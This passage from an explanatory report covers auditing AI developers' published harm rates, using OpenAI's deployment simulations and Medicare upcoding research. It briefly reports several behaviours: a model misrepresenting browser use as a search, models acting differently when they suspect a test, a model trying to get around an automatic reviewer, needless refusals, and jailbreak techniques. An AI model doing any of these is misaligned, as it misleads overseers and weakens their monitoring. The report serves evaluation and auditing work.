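| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. In the corrected analysis, simulation narrowly beat the hard prompts, but the researchers caution against treating that result as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change, which was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories.

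Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a disallowed-content category's real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts. This is probably the most useful result for a release decision, though it is based on only 13 cases.

The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the categories range from about one to several hundred cases per 100,000 replies. Any method that ranks extremism as rarer than invented facts will produce a high correlation.

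The researchers measure each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is equivalent to forecasting 10 when the real rate is 15. The worst errors were about ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

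Harassment deserves a closer look, because it is the category OpenAI quotes for GPT-5.6.

| Model | Forecast harassment rate (per 100,000 replies) | Real rate | Real ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |

The simulation underestimated the real rate all three times, by a similar factor. If the GPT-5.6 forecast were too low by a similar factor, the real rate would be about 15 to 17 per 100,000 instead of 8.6. The error may be smaller this time, since OpenAI has changed its pipeline, and Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to fixable differences between the simulated and real environments. An auditor can find out by asking for the production rate that the same grader found after GPT-5.6's release.

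The median error of only 1.2 that OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card comes from a test on GPT-5.5, not from the GPT-5.6 forecast. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. The test measures how faithfully the simulation reproduces a known deployment, but it leaves out any change in what people ask once they have a new model.

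### How each choice could move the rate

A harm rate depends on the unit sampled. Williams and colleagues drew individual user messages at random, while in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI describes sampling uniformly among conversations and regenerating the final reply. These may be the same procedure, but if they aren't, the results could differ a lot. Suppose 90% of conversations contain 2 replies and 10% contain 20, and harassment occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies in the short conversations and 20 of every 100,000 in the long ones. Drawing replies at random gives a rate of about 13 per 100,000. Drawing conversations at random and grading one reply from each gives 6.5, because the long conversations contain more than half of the replies but are only a tenth of the conversations.

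The choice of grader affects a published harm rate most when harms are rare. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for uncommon behaviours. Suppose the true rate is 4.5 per 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of real violations but also wrongly flags 5 of every 100,000 harmless replies. The measured rate would be 8.6 per 100,000, and more than half of the flags would be false. A later change of grader could greatly lower the published rate even if the number of actual harms stayed the same.

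Safeguards can change how two models compare, as well as each model's rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes placing models in realistic workplace software and recording unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments. Without instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate was 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, the company's newer flagship, and 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Astra's rate was therefore 18% of Sol's without the instructions and 38% with them. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a developer that switched from one to the other between reports would show a trend even if neither model had changed.

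The harm categories in the GPT-5.6 card differ from those in the card before it. OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" in its table of hard-prompt scores and explained that the two overlapped. Each score is the share of replies that did not break the policy.

| Row | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.5 card | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate, GPT-5.5 card | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
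| Merged row, GPT-5.6 card | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 |

For the three older models, the merged scores are exactly the old hate scores. Pooling the two sets of prompts would have produced scores between the old hate and harassment scores, about 0.87 for GPT-5.4 if the sets were equally large. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI removed the harassment prompts from the table, perhaps because it judged them redundant. But models had scored 10 to 15 points lower on harassment than on hate, so the two tests were not interchangeable, and the merged row looks better than the pair it replaced. GPT-5.5's rise to 1.000 probably reflects the translation requests that OpenAI had already blamed for the lower score. An auditor could ask OpenAI how many of the old harassment prompts remain, and whether the forecast of 8.6, which still refers to a harassment policy, includes hate.

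The severity cut-off can matter even more than the category. OpenAI also simulated GPT-6 Astra on its employees' tasks in Codex, its coding agent, and graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received a flag at severity 3 or above on 0.063% of tasks and at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62%. Either figure is a true description of the model, and the second is more than 200 times the first.

Changes in measurement between reports distort trends the most. GPT-5.4's real harassment rate was 63.4 and the forecast for GPT-5.6 is 8.6, an apparent fall of 86%. OpenAI doesn't claim this improvement, and it warns that its pipeline has changed too much to compare even GPT-5.5's production rates with the forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card. It also expects GPT-5.6 Sol to violate its content policies about as often as GPT-5.5 on average, so most of any real improvement must have come with GPT-5.5. Yet the failure rate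 on hard harassment prompts fell only from 21% to 18% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Hard-prompt scores predict production rates poorly, but a change in measurement still seems more likely than a sevenfold improvement.

A developer can prevent this problem by running the old and new methods once on the same sample and publishing both results. OpenAI did something close to this in September, when it revised several tests and scored GPT-5.6 Sol again. Sol's rate of trying to get around an automatic reviewer was 5% on the original test and 7.3% on the revised one. The model was the same both times, so the difference shows the effect of revising the test.

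### Rules for which traffic enters the data

No developer can count every conversation, because some users refuse to share their data, as is their right, and a grader that reads only text cannot judge a conversation about a photograph. The auditor should look at how the developer chose the exclusions and whether it applied them evenly. The rules below are inferences from hospital practice and the arithmetic of the ratio, not established standards for AI reports.

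The developer should decide which conversations to count using facts it knew before the model replied. Excluding accounts banned for abuse breaks this principle, because a ban often follows a harmful exchange, which is then excluded too. Excluding conversations that users deleted also breaks it if people tend to delete the ones that went badly. Excluding conversations labelled adversarial raises a further problem, because the developer decides which conversations get that label.

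A harm-rate report should also give the amount of traffic each exclusion rule removes. New York did this for heart surgery by publishing the number of cardiogenic-shock patients left out of its reports. OpenAI names the groups it leaves out of the GPT-5.6 forecast but doesn't give their shares of traffic, so outsiders can't work out how much the exclusions might change the rate. If the excluded conversations were 30% of the total and had twice the harassment rate, the rate for all traffic would be 11.2 per 100,000 instead of 8.6. If they had half the rate, it would be 7.3. The card gives no evidence about which is closer. People who opt out may be more careful about privacy, or they may be more likely to have harmful conversations they want to hide.

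Without reading private conversations, an auditor can check whether the excluded traffic looks riskier. OpenAI already runs automatic filters for biological and cyber misuse over all conversations with its recent models, and the auditor could compare how often they trigger for users who share data and users who don't. Lawyers would need to determine whether a privacy policy permits that count.

Observed and expected harms must come from the same traffic. The invented chatbot from the first section had 1,098 observed harms against 915 expected, a ratio of 1.20. Suppose conversations with attached files account for a tenth of each figure, and the grader can't read files. The ratio stays at 1.20 if the developer drops those conversations from both figures, but falls to 1.08 if it drops them only from the observed harms. This mistake is easy to make when one team counts the harms and another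 computes the expected figure.

Finally, the rules should stay the same from one period to the next. A developer that changed its default setting for data sharing would change who is in the sample, even if the safety team kept every definition fixed.

### Production rates, test scores and risk-adjusted rates

A system card can contain figures that look alike but measure different things. A score on hard prompts measures how a model handles cases chosen to make it fail. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the hard harassment prompts, but the rate in production was 0.063%, more than 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that its hard-prompt error rates do not represent average traffic.

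| Source | Rates on ordinary traffic | Hard-prompt scores | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, four GPT-5 models | Forecast and real rates, 20 categories | Yes, for comparison | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 card (July 2026) | Forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol only, in ChatGPT and internal coding | Yes, for Sol and two smaller models | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | Simulated rates for internal coding tasks | Yes | No |

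The model-safety section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives hard-prompt scores for disallowed content but no forecast like the 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers therefore cannot track the harassment rate from July to September.

OpenAI's matched simulations come closest to a risk-adjusted rate. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or above. If Sol is the reference system, the observed count is 34, the expected count is 73 and the ratio is 0.47, though OpenAI does not describe the result in these terms. Because both models faced the same tasks, the comparison needed no risk scores that someone could inflate. OpenAI still controls the grader, the severity scale and the choice of tasks.

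The simulation could understate harm, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This result is reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

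These findings concern OpenAI alone. An auditor who wants to know whether Anthropic or Google gives production rates has to check their system cards, since no rule requires them to follow OpenAI's format. According to Ryan's news report *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. The company advises developers to check automatic graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document how they configured each test.

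A reported change in a harm rate may be due to chance. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 forecasts for changes since GPT-5.5 at the 10% significance level, without correcting for the number of categories. Two changes in disallowed content were significant, a 40% rise in sexual content and a roughly 40% fall in unsafe replies about mental health. If OpenAI tested the 11 content categories that Williams and colleagues used, about one significant result would be expected even if no rate had changed.

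### Checklist for a risk-adjusted harm rate

The GPT-5.6 card has no entry for expected harms or strata, because OpenAI does not claim a risk-adjusted rate there. A developer that does claim one should supply every item below.

| Item | What the developer must state | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reply, conversation or user; sampling method; sample size | Comparing the rate with any other |
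| System and period | Product, model version, start and end dates | Matching the figure to the logs |
| Traffic | Every exclusion, the date of the rule, the share of traffic it removes | Seeing whether harms left with the excluded cases |
| Harm categories | Policy wording, severity cut-off, any merged or renamed category | Counting the harms again |
| Grader | Model, version, prompt, error rates against human reviewers | Separating changes in behaviour from changes in grading |
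| Safeguards | Which ones were on; whether the rate covers replies written or replies shown | Knowing what reached users |
| Count or forecast | For a forecast, the method and its past errors in each category | Judging how far off the figure could be |
| Expected harms | Reference system, source of the risk scores, date the developer fixed them | Testing for inflated scores |
| Strata | Definition of each, number of conversations, O and E in each | Testing the adversarial label |
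| Uncertainty | Number of harms behind each rate, intervals, number of comparisons tested | Telling a real change from noise |
| Changes | Each change since the last report, with the figure calculated both ways | Reading any trend |
| Records | Which logs, original labels and old model versions still exist | Relabelling and re-scoring the same cases |

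## Testing for inflated risk scores

A provider that scores the same conversations higher raises E and so reports a lower ratio. The best-studied case of this is in Medicare, which pays private insurers more for patients with higher risk scores. Economists have spent more than a decade trying to measure how much of that recorded risk is real. Auditors of AI systems can borrow some of their methods, and have an advantage over Medicare's auditors because they can score the same conversation twice.

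### How scores rise while the traffic stays the same

Suppose a classifier scores every conversation from 0 to 1, and the provider labels everything above 0.80 adversarial. For the invented chatbot from the first section, 50,000 conversations score above 0.80. If another 19,300 score between 0.70 and 0.80, lowering the threshold to 0.70 adds 183 to E and reduces the ratio from 1.20 to 1.00. This requires changing only one number in a settings file, and a team might do it for a good reason, such as catching more attacks.

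A provider can also record more risk factors per conversation. Many risk models add points for features of a case. For a chatbot, these might include a mention of a weapon, an earlier refusal or a phrase common in jailbreaks. A second detector will find features that the first one missed, and each extra feature raises the score. Medicare insurers do something similar through chart reviews, searching doctors' notes for diagnoses missing from the doctors' bills. In *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers*, by the US health-policy research group KFF, 62% of Medicare Advantage enrollees had at least one chart-review record in 2022, and the added diagnoses, some of which were surely correct, raised payments for about one enrollee in six.

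Refitting the risk model can raise scores without changing any label. Suppose the chatbot's provider updates its reference rates using its own data from the quarter in which the ratio was 1.20. The reference rate for adversarial conversations rises from 1,000 to 1,276 per 100,000, and the rate for sensitive conversations rises from 50 to 60. On the same traffic, E is now 1,098, so the ratio falls to 1.00 even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed. If the chatbot then improves by 10%, the provider will report 0.90, although the chatbot is still 8% worse than the original reference system.

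### Scoring the prompt after seeing the response

A risk score should describe what the system faced before it acted. Similarly, in hospitals, a patient who arrives with pneumonia is a harder case, while one who catches it on the ward may be a victim of poor care. American hospitals therefore have to mark whether each diagnosis on a Medicare claim was present on admission. Since 2008 Medicare has also refused to pay extra for certain complications that patients acquire in hospital, which gives hospitals a reason besides risk adjustment to mark them as already present.

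Suppose 50 surgical patients, each with a 2% risk of death, catch pneumonia in hospital and 10 of them die. Correct coding gives 1 expected death. If the hospital instead codes the pneumonia as present on admission, and the model assigns such patients a 20% risk, the expected deaths rise to 10. The ratio of observed to expected deaths then falls from 10 to 1, which hides the hospital's failure.

A chatbot provider makes the same mistake when it scores a prompt after reading the reply, because a prompt that led to a harmful answer looks more dangerous in hindsight. With only three strata, moving all 270 harmful conversations from the sensitive stratum to the adversarial one adds only 2.6 to E. The effect is much larger when each conversation has its own score. If the scoring model has seen the replies and gives the 1,098 harmful conversations an average score of about 0.17, E rises by 183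 and the ratio reaches 1.00, although only about one conversation in 9,000 has had its score changed.

Refusals cause a different error, which does affect strata. When a chatbot declines to answer an ordinary question about medication, a labeller who reads the refusal may conclude that the user had bad intentions. Each refused conversation mislabelled as adversarial instead of sensitive raises E and adds nothing to O. Needless refusals could therefore improve a chatbot's ratio without anyone intending it.

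An auditor can test for inflated risk scores by running the provider's own scorer on the prompts alone and comparing the total with the one for the full conversations. Longer conversations are harder to test because later user messages react to earlier replies. Cutting each conversation just before the reply being judged, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations, removes that reply but keeps any earlier provocation by the model. Scoring only the opening message avoids this problem but misses users who only later reveal what they want.

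### How Geruso and Layton separated upcoding from sicker patients

Older Americans can choose between traditional Medicare, which pays doctors mostly for the procedures they perform, and Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer for each person it covers. The payment is a base amount, about $10,000 a year in 2014, multiplied by the person's risk score. The score depends on age, sex and the diagnoses recorded in the previous year, and it averages 1.0 in traditional Medicare.

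Comparing average risk scores in private plans and traditional Medicare doesn't measure inflation, because different people choose each programme. In the data for *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015), private insurers coded more heavily, but their enrollees still had lower average scores because healthier people were joining private plans. The averages alone would wrongly suggest that private insurers under-record illness.

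Geruso and Layton solved this by averaging over everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever programme they had chosen. Let θ be the share of those people in private plans, and let ρ be the amount that joining a private plan adds to a person's score. In the simplest case, where ρ is the same for everyone,

county average = average under traditional coding + ρ × θ

A county's overall health stays the same when people move between programmes. If private insurers code the same way as traditional Medicare, ρ is zero and the county's average risk score doesn't change, however healthy the movers are. If the average rises as people move to private insurers, ρ is the slope of that rise.

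For example, suppose a county has 1,000 people with an average score of 1.00, and 100 healthy people with scores of 0.70 switch from traditional Medicare to private plans. The average within traditional Medicare rises because healthy people have left, so that rise is not evidence of a change in coding. If the private plans also score the people who switched at 0.70, the county average stays at 1.00. If the plans score them at 0.764, the county average rises to 1.0064. Private enrolment grew by 10 percentage points, so the extra score per person who switched is 0.0064 / 0.10 = 0.064.

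Geruso and Layton needed a large shift in enrolment, which came after 2006, when Medicare added a drug benefit available only through private insurers. The share of people in private plans doubled nationally between 2005 and 2011, and it grew much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton followed 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011, comparing each county with itself over time and removing changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

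Private plans might still have grown fastest in counties where people were becoming sicker. The researchers could check this because a person who switches in January carries the previous year's diagnoses into the new plan. Heavier coding therefore can't affect the county average until the following year, whereas there is no reason to expect the same delay from worsening health. Private enrolment had close to zero effect on the average score in the same year, and the effect appeared a year later. The researchers also found no link between private enrolment and deaths among people aged 65 and over, cancer cases counted by an independent registry, or the age-and-sex part of the score, which insurers can't alter.

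Risk scores in private Medicare plans were 6.4% higher in the first year than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, and 8.7% higher by the second. A 6.4% rise in a county's true risk would be equivalent to 39% of its Medicare population developing diabetes. The increase in scores over traditional Medicare was about 16% in plans owned by doctors or hospitals and about 6% in other private plans.

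In a second test, Geruso and Layton used Massachusetts insurance claims to follow 10,337 people who chose private plans at 65 and 34,901 who chose traditional Medicare with a supplementary policy. They scored everyone with the same formula. The two groups' scores had moved in parallel for up to three years before they turned 65. Afterwards the private group's scores rose 4.7% to 5.8% more on average, and the gap reached about 10% after three years. This test covers only people in their mid-sixties in one state, but it produced a similar result to the county study under quite different assumptions.

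The study calls the whole gap upcoding, but the gap includes real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare had no financial reason to record. "Coding intensity" is a more exact name, because the method can't separate fraud from thorough record-keeping. The method also measures the gap for people who switched during those years, who may differ from other enrollees.

The result for provider-owned plans matters most for AI. An ordinary insurer that wants higher scores has to persuade independent doctors to record more diagnoses, while a plan owned by doctors needs less persuasion. At an AI developer, the safety team can write the label, run the classifier and report the ratio without involving an outside doctor. By inference, AI developers are closer to the 16% case than to the 6% case. Geruso and Layton caution that integrated plans may produce higher scores for reasons other than closer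 ties with doctors, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

### Why Medicare's auditors disagree about the size of the inflation

The best-known current estimate is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the March report of the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. MedPAC compares people in private Medicare plans with people in traditional Medicare who match them on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and whether they live in a nursing home. It assumes that people who match on these facts are equally healthy on average, and attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding.

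By this method, private plans' scores will be about 10% too high in 2026. The law requires CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, to reduce them by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never reduced them by more. The reduction applies to the inflated scores, so they remain about 4% too high (1.103 × 0.941 = 1.038), which is projected to cost Medicare $22 billion.

The estimate would be much higher without V28, a revised risk model that CMS phased in from 2024 to 2026. V28 removed diagnoses that private insurers recorded far more often than traditional Medicare's doctors did. These included angina, a type of chest pain that the heaviest-coding fifth of private contracts had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. CMS also gave diabetes the same weight with or without recorded complications, so insurers no longer gained by recording a more severe form. MedPAC scored 2024 enrollees under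 both models and found an excess of about 18% under the old one and 9% under the new one.

In a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026, *MedPAC*) wrote that an analysis by CMS leaders put the excess at "just 1.5-2%", compared with the commission's 10%. Albanese and three colleagues published that analysis in *Health Affairs Scholar* in early 2026.

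Buck's comparison is misleading. According to *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026), the 1.5 to 2 points are what remains after the 5.9% reduction. The commission's matching figure is 4%, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about two, not the five or more that the memo implies.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the use of data from different years. Albanese and colleagues applied V28 to 2022 data and found that it roughly halved an estimate made with the commission's method. The commission's figure for 2022 under the old model is 17%. Half of that is 8.5%, which the statutory reduction lowers to about 2%, almost exactly what Albanese and colleagues report. The commission instead starts from 2024, when the excess under V28 was about 9%, and adds 0.7 points of growth a year.

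The dispute is largely about what insurers have done since 2022. Albanese and colleagues assume that insurers did not change their coding in response to V28, and Adler and colleagues conclude that the Albanese team probably overstates how much the new model helps. MedPAC admits that its projection makes no explicit allowance for that response either. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, expect insurers to adapt, and report that companies are already selling training and AI tools for raising scores under the new model. In a January fact sheet, CMS (2026) forecast that the underlying coding trend would raise private plans' scores by 2.45% in 2027. That figure is the growth in private scores alone, so it should not be added to either estimate of the excess over traditional Medicare.

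The commission has also lowered its estimate of the excess for 2025, measured before the statutory reduction, from 16.4% in March 2025 to 12.5% a year later. The first scores calculated under V28 accounted for 1.8 points of the fall, a slower recent trend for another 1.8 and a technical revision for 0.3. Critics treat such revisions as a sign of unreliable methods, and Buck cites a report that an earlier change of method nearly quadrupled the commission's estimate of overpayments. Defenses of the estimates, such as Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), call them "highly credible" because the commission publishes its method and reviewers examine it every year. The commission's estimate is also not unusually high, since two of the recent studies it reviews put the excess in 2021 at 17.4% and 18.6%, slightly above its own figure.

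Medicare's auditors have national data on tens of millions of people, a published scoring formula and two decades of practice, yet their estimates of inflation still differ by a factor of two. An auditor of an AI developer should expect to do no better, and should report a range of inflation instead of one number, because different values in the range can put the developer on either side of the reference. If a developer reports a ratio of 0.97, inflation of 1.5% makes the corrected ratio 0.985, which is still better than the reference, but inflation of 4% makes it 1.01, which is worse.

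### Scoring the same conversations again

A person can't be in a private plan and traditional Medicare at the same time, so Geruso and Layton had to use county averages to infer how the same person would score in the other. An auditor can run any number of scorers over the same conversation log. The tests below are inferences from the Medicare work, and their numbers come from the invented chatbot.

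**Frozen reference model.** Before the quarter begins, the developer deposits a copy of its risk model with the auditor. At the end, the auditor runs that copy on the quarter's conversations and compares its E with the reported one. The change in E since the previous quarter then splits into two parts:

total change = change in traffic × change in scoring

Suppose E was 9.00 per 100,000 conversations last quarter and the developer reports 10.98 this quarter, a rise of 22%. Scoring this quarter's traffic with the frozen model gives an E of 9.15. Changes in traffic therefore raised E by 1.7% (9.15 ÷ 9.00), and the new scoring raised it by a further 20% (10.98 ÷ 9.15). A reported observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 would be 1.20 with the frozen scores.

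The frozen copy of the scoring system must include every step between the raw text and the final score. Medicare's formula is public and identical for every insurer, yet scores rose because insurers supply the diagnoses that go into it. A developer that froze its formula but kept improving the detectors that feed it could see its scores rise in the same way.

Frozen models also go out of date. A detector frozen in January may miss a jailbreak that spread in March and score some real attacks as harmless. A gap between the frozen and reported scores is therefore a reason to read the conversations where they differ, but it doesn't prove inflation by itself.

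**Independent model.** A frozen model can reveal only changes since the freeze. If the developer's scores were too high from the start, the auditor needs a scorer that the developer didn't build. This model could follow the commission's use of age and sex and rely on facts the safety team can't alter, such as the product, the country and the age of the account. It will predict single conversations badly, but it can show that a developer labels twice as much traffic adversarial as developers of similar products do. Like the commission's method, it can wrongly suggest inflation when the developer's users really are riskier than those facts indicate.

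An auditor needs more than one independent risk model to judge a single company. MedPAC found three insurers whose scores were between 14.5% and 14.9% too high under the old model. Under the new model, V28, the excess was 8.6% for the first, 0.5% for the second and 11.8% for the third. An auditor using only V28 would clear the second insurer, while one using only the old model would treat all three alike. The two models count different diagnoses, so the sensible next step is to find out which diagnoses each insurer recorded so heavily. MedPAC (2026), a conference poster on the same data, reported that V28 took 11.5 points off insurers with an excess of 20% to 25% but only 1.6 points off those slightly below traditional Medicare, so on average the new model had a larger effect on the heaviest coders.

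**Identical prompts for different teams.** Large developers may have several teams that label traffic for different products. Their raw results reflect both labelling habits and differences in users, so an auditor can isolate the labelling habits by giving every team the same batch of conversations. A shared batch also needs fewer labels to detect a difference, which saves money when people do the labelling. The same holds when comparing two labelling rules. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 random conversations labelled under an old rule, which finds 50 adversarial conversations, and a new one, which finds 69. If each rule were applied to a separate sample of 10,000, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Now suppose both rules are applied to the same sample and disagree on only 19 conversations, with the new rule choosing the higher label each time. If disagreements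 were equally likely to go either way, the odds against all 19 going the same way would be more than 200,000 to 1.

*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* makes a similar proposal for whole insurers: ranking private contracts by coding intensity to help auditors decide which to examine first. A developer's teams could be ranked the same way, and the auditor could start with the highest-ranked team.

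**Scores just above the threshold.** When staff or software raise individual conversations' scores to get them over a threshold, there are too few scores just below it and too many just above. If the threshold is 0.80 and the scores thin out smoothly, an auditor might expect about 5,000 conversations between 0.78 and 0.80 and 4,600 between 0.80 and 0.82. Finding 2,000 and 7,600 would suggest that about 3,000 had been moved. Researchers used the same idea to look for deaths that American hospitals had delayed past day 30.

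Scores can bunch at 0.80 without gaming, because a language model that rates risk often chooses round numbers. The auditor should look for similar bunching at 0.70 and 0.90, which are not thresholds, and at 0.80 in the frozen model's scores. The test also misses the easiest form of gaming, which is to lower the threshold itself, because that creates no bunching.

Some kinds of inflation escape some of the tests.

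| How the scores rose | Frozen model | Independent model | Same prompts, several teams | Bunching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Detects it | Detects it if large | Only if other teams kept the old threshold | Misses it |
| More risk factors per conversation | Detects it if the detectors are frozen too | Detects it if large | Only if teams differ | Only if staff add factors to cross a line |
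| Refitting on a bad quarter | Detects it | Detects it if fitted on other data | Misses it if teams share a model | Misses it |
| Scoring after seeing the reply | Only if run on prompts alone | Only if run on prompts alone | Only if one team sees the replies and another doesn't | Misses it |
| Moving single conversations over the line | Detects it | Detects it if large | Only if teams differ | Detects it |

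### The stage-migration trap

An auditor who lacks the logs cannot detect relabelling by comparing each stratum's harm rate in the published table with its expected rate. If adversarial conversations should end in harm 1% of the time and do so about 1% of the time, the label can seem sound even though conversations have been relabelled.

Cancer doctors encountered the problem, which they call stage migration, when better scans began to find small tumours that had already spread in patients they would once have classed as early-stage. Those patients moved to the late-stage group. Survival rose in both groups, although no patient lived any longer, because the patients who moved were sicker than the rest of the early-stage group and healthier than the rest of the late-stage group.

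The same thing happens when the chatbot's provider relabels 19,300 sensitive conversations as adversarial. About 12 of them ended in harm, a rate of 0.06%, compared with 1.28% in the adversarial stratum before the relabeling. Adding them lowers the adversarial rate to 0.94% (650 harms in 69,300 conversations), so the chatbot appears to have become better at resisting attacks.

The expected rate for the adversarial stratum is still 1%, which gives 693 expected harms. Before the relabelling, the stratum clearly failed the check, with 638 harms against 500 expected. It now passes, with 650 harms against 693 expected, a difference well within what chance can produce.

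Real improvement can produce the same table. Suppose the provider relabels nothing, but 19,300 more users attack the chatbot this quarter and 19,300 fewer ask sensitive questions. Suppose the chatbot has also become better at refusing, so only 0.94% of attacks succeed.

| | Before | After relabelling | Better chatbot, more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial conversations | 50,000 | 69,300 | 69,300 |
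| Harms among them | 638 | 650 | 650 |
| Adversarial harm rate | 1.28% | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Adversarial O/E | 1.28 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Sensitive O/E | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| All harms | 1,098 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| Overall O/E | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns are identical, so no calculation on the published figures can tell them apart. The unchanged number of harms doesn't help, because it could mean that the provider inflated its risk scores for the same traffic or that its system handled more dangerous traffic more safely. The provider's labels are the only evidence of whether the traffic changed.

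A provider's table looks even better if the provider relabels the riskier sensitive conversations as adversarial. If the 19,300 relabeled conversations had a harm rate of 0.2%, 39 harms would move with them. The sensitive rate would fall from 0.060% to 0.054% and the adversarial rate would fall to 0.98%, even though the chatbot caused the same number of harms.

The auditor can use the logs and a frozen model to identify the 19,300 conversations that changed label, then replay their prompts through the reference system and count the harms. If the conversations are real attacks, the reference system should cause about 193 harms, and the provider's ratio of 1.00 is correct. If they are ordinary sensitive conversations, it should cause about 10. The correct reference rate for the enlarged adversarial stratum is then 0.74%, which returns E to 915 and the ratio to 1.20. A random sample of 2,000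 prompts would be enough, because the auditor would expect about 20 harms in the first case and 1 in the second.

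## Testing the adversarial label

An auditor can replay conversations through the reference system to see how risky they were, but this doesn't show whether the users were attackers. A labeller can call a conversation adversarial because of the user's intent, the user's technique, or the harm that resulted. The choice of criterion matters a great deal for the invented chatbot, because adversarial conversations account for more than half of its expected harms.

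### Intent, technique and outcome

The word "adversarial" mainly describes a user's intent, but a labeller sees only what the user typed. Even investigators with far more evidence can fail to establish intent. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, an overview of lawsuits against OpenAI, includes a man's claim that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. North Carolina prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but later dropped the case, saying the evidence was insufficient.

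A prompt's technique is easier to check than its purpose because the technique is in the text. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". That definition combines a technique with a purpose, but a detector can look only for the technique, such as a fictional frame, a claimed profession or a second attempt after a refusal, and innocent people do all of these things.

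Outcome is the simplest basis to apply. If the chatbot produced something harmful, the labeller assumes that the user pushed it there.

| User | By intent | By technique | By outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in crisis who rephrases a refused question | Arguable: wants the refused answer, but is the one at risk | Adversarial | Adversarial if the chatbot gives a harmful answer |
| Security researcher who asks for attack code | Not adversarial if the work is authorised | Adversarial | Adversarial if the chatbot gives a harmful answer |
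| Novelist who asks how a character would commit a crime | Not adversarial | Adversarial if the detector counts fictional frames | Adversarial if the chatbot gives a harmful answer |
| Child who gives a false age | Not adversarial: wants access, not harm | Usually not adversarial | Adversarial if the chatbot gives a harmful answer |

The last column is the same in every row because the outcome basis ignores the user altogether.

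People in crisis are the hardest case for the adversarial label. Someone who rephrases a request after a refusal looks like an attacker to a detector, yet safeguards exist largely to protect people like this. OpenAI tests its models on mental health and self-harm with what it calls "adversarial user simulations", long conversations in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy in about 14% of its replies in the self-harm conversations, which were deliberately difficult. "Adversarial" is a reasonable word for a demanding test, but in a harm-rate report it would put suicidal users in the same stratum as people trying to build weapons. A separate stratum for users in crisis, with its own reference rate, would account for the difficulty of these conversations without treating the users as opponents.

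The case of the **security researcher** shows that risk adjustment doesn't require assigning blame. A researcher's jailbreak is as hard to resist as a criminal's, so a reference system would fail on both about equally often, and they can share a risk score. A provider can treat the conversation differently if it has verified the researcher in advance. OpenAI, for instance, reserves its most sensitive cyber capabilities for "trusted defenders". An output the provider has authorised isn't a harm, so the conversation should be removed from both O and E.

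A broad detector can mislabel as adversarial a novelist who asks for a crime scene. Most such requests are easy to answer safely, so a detector that flags every request framed as fiction fills the adversarial stratum with low-risk conversations that carry high risk scores.

**The child** has got past the provider's age check. OpenAI applies extra protections to users it believes may be under 18, so a child it mistakes for an adult doesn't get them. Labelling that child adversarial would excuse the provider for harm that followed its own failed check.

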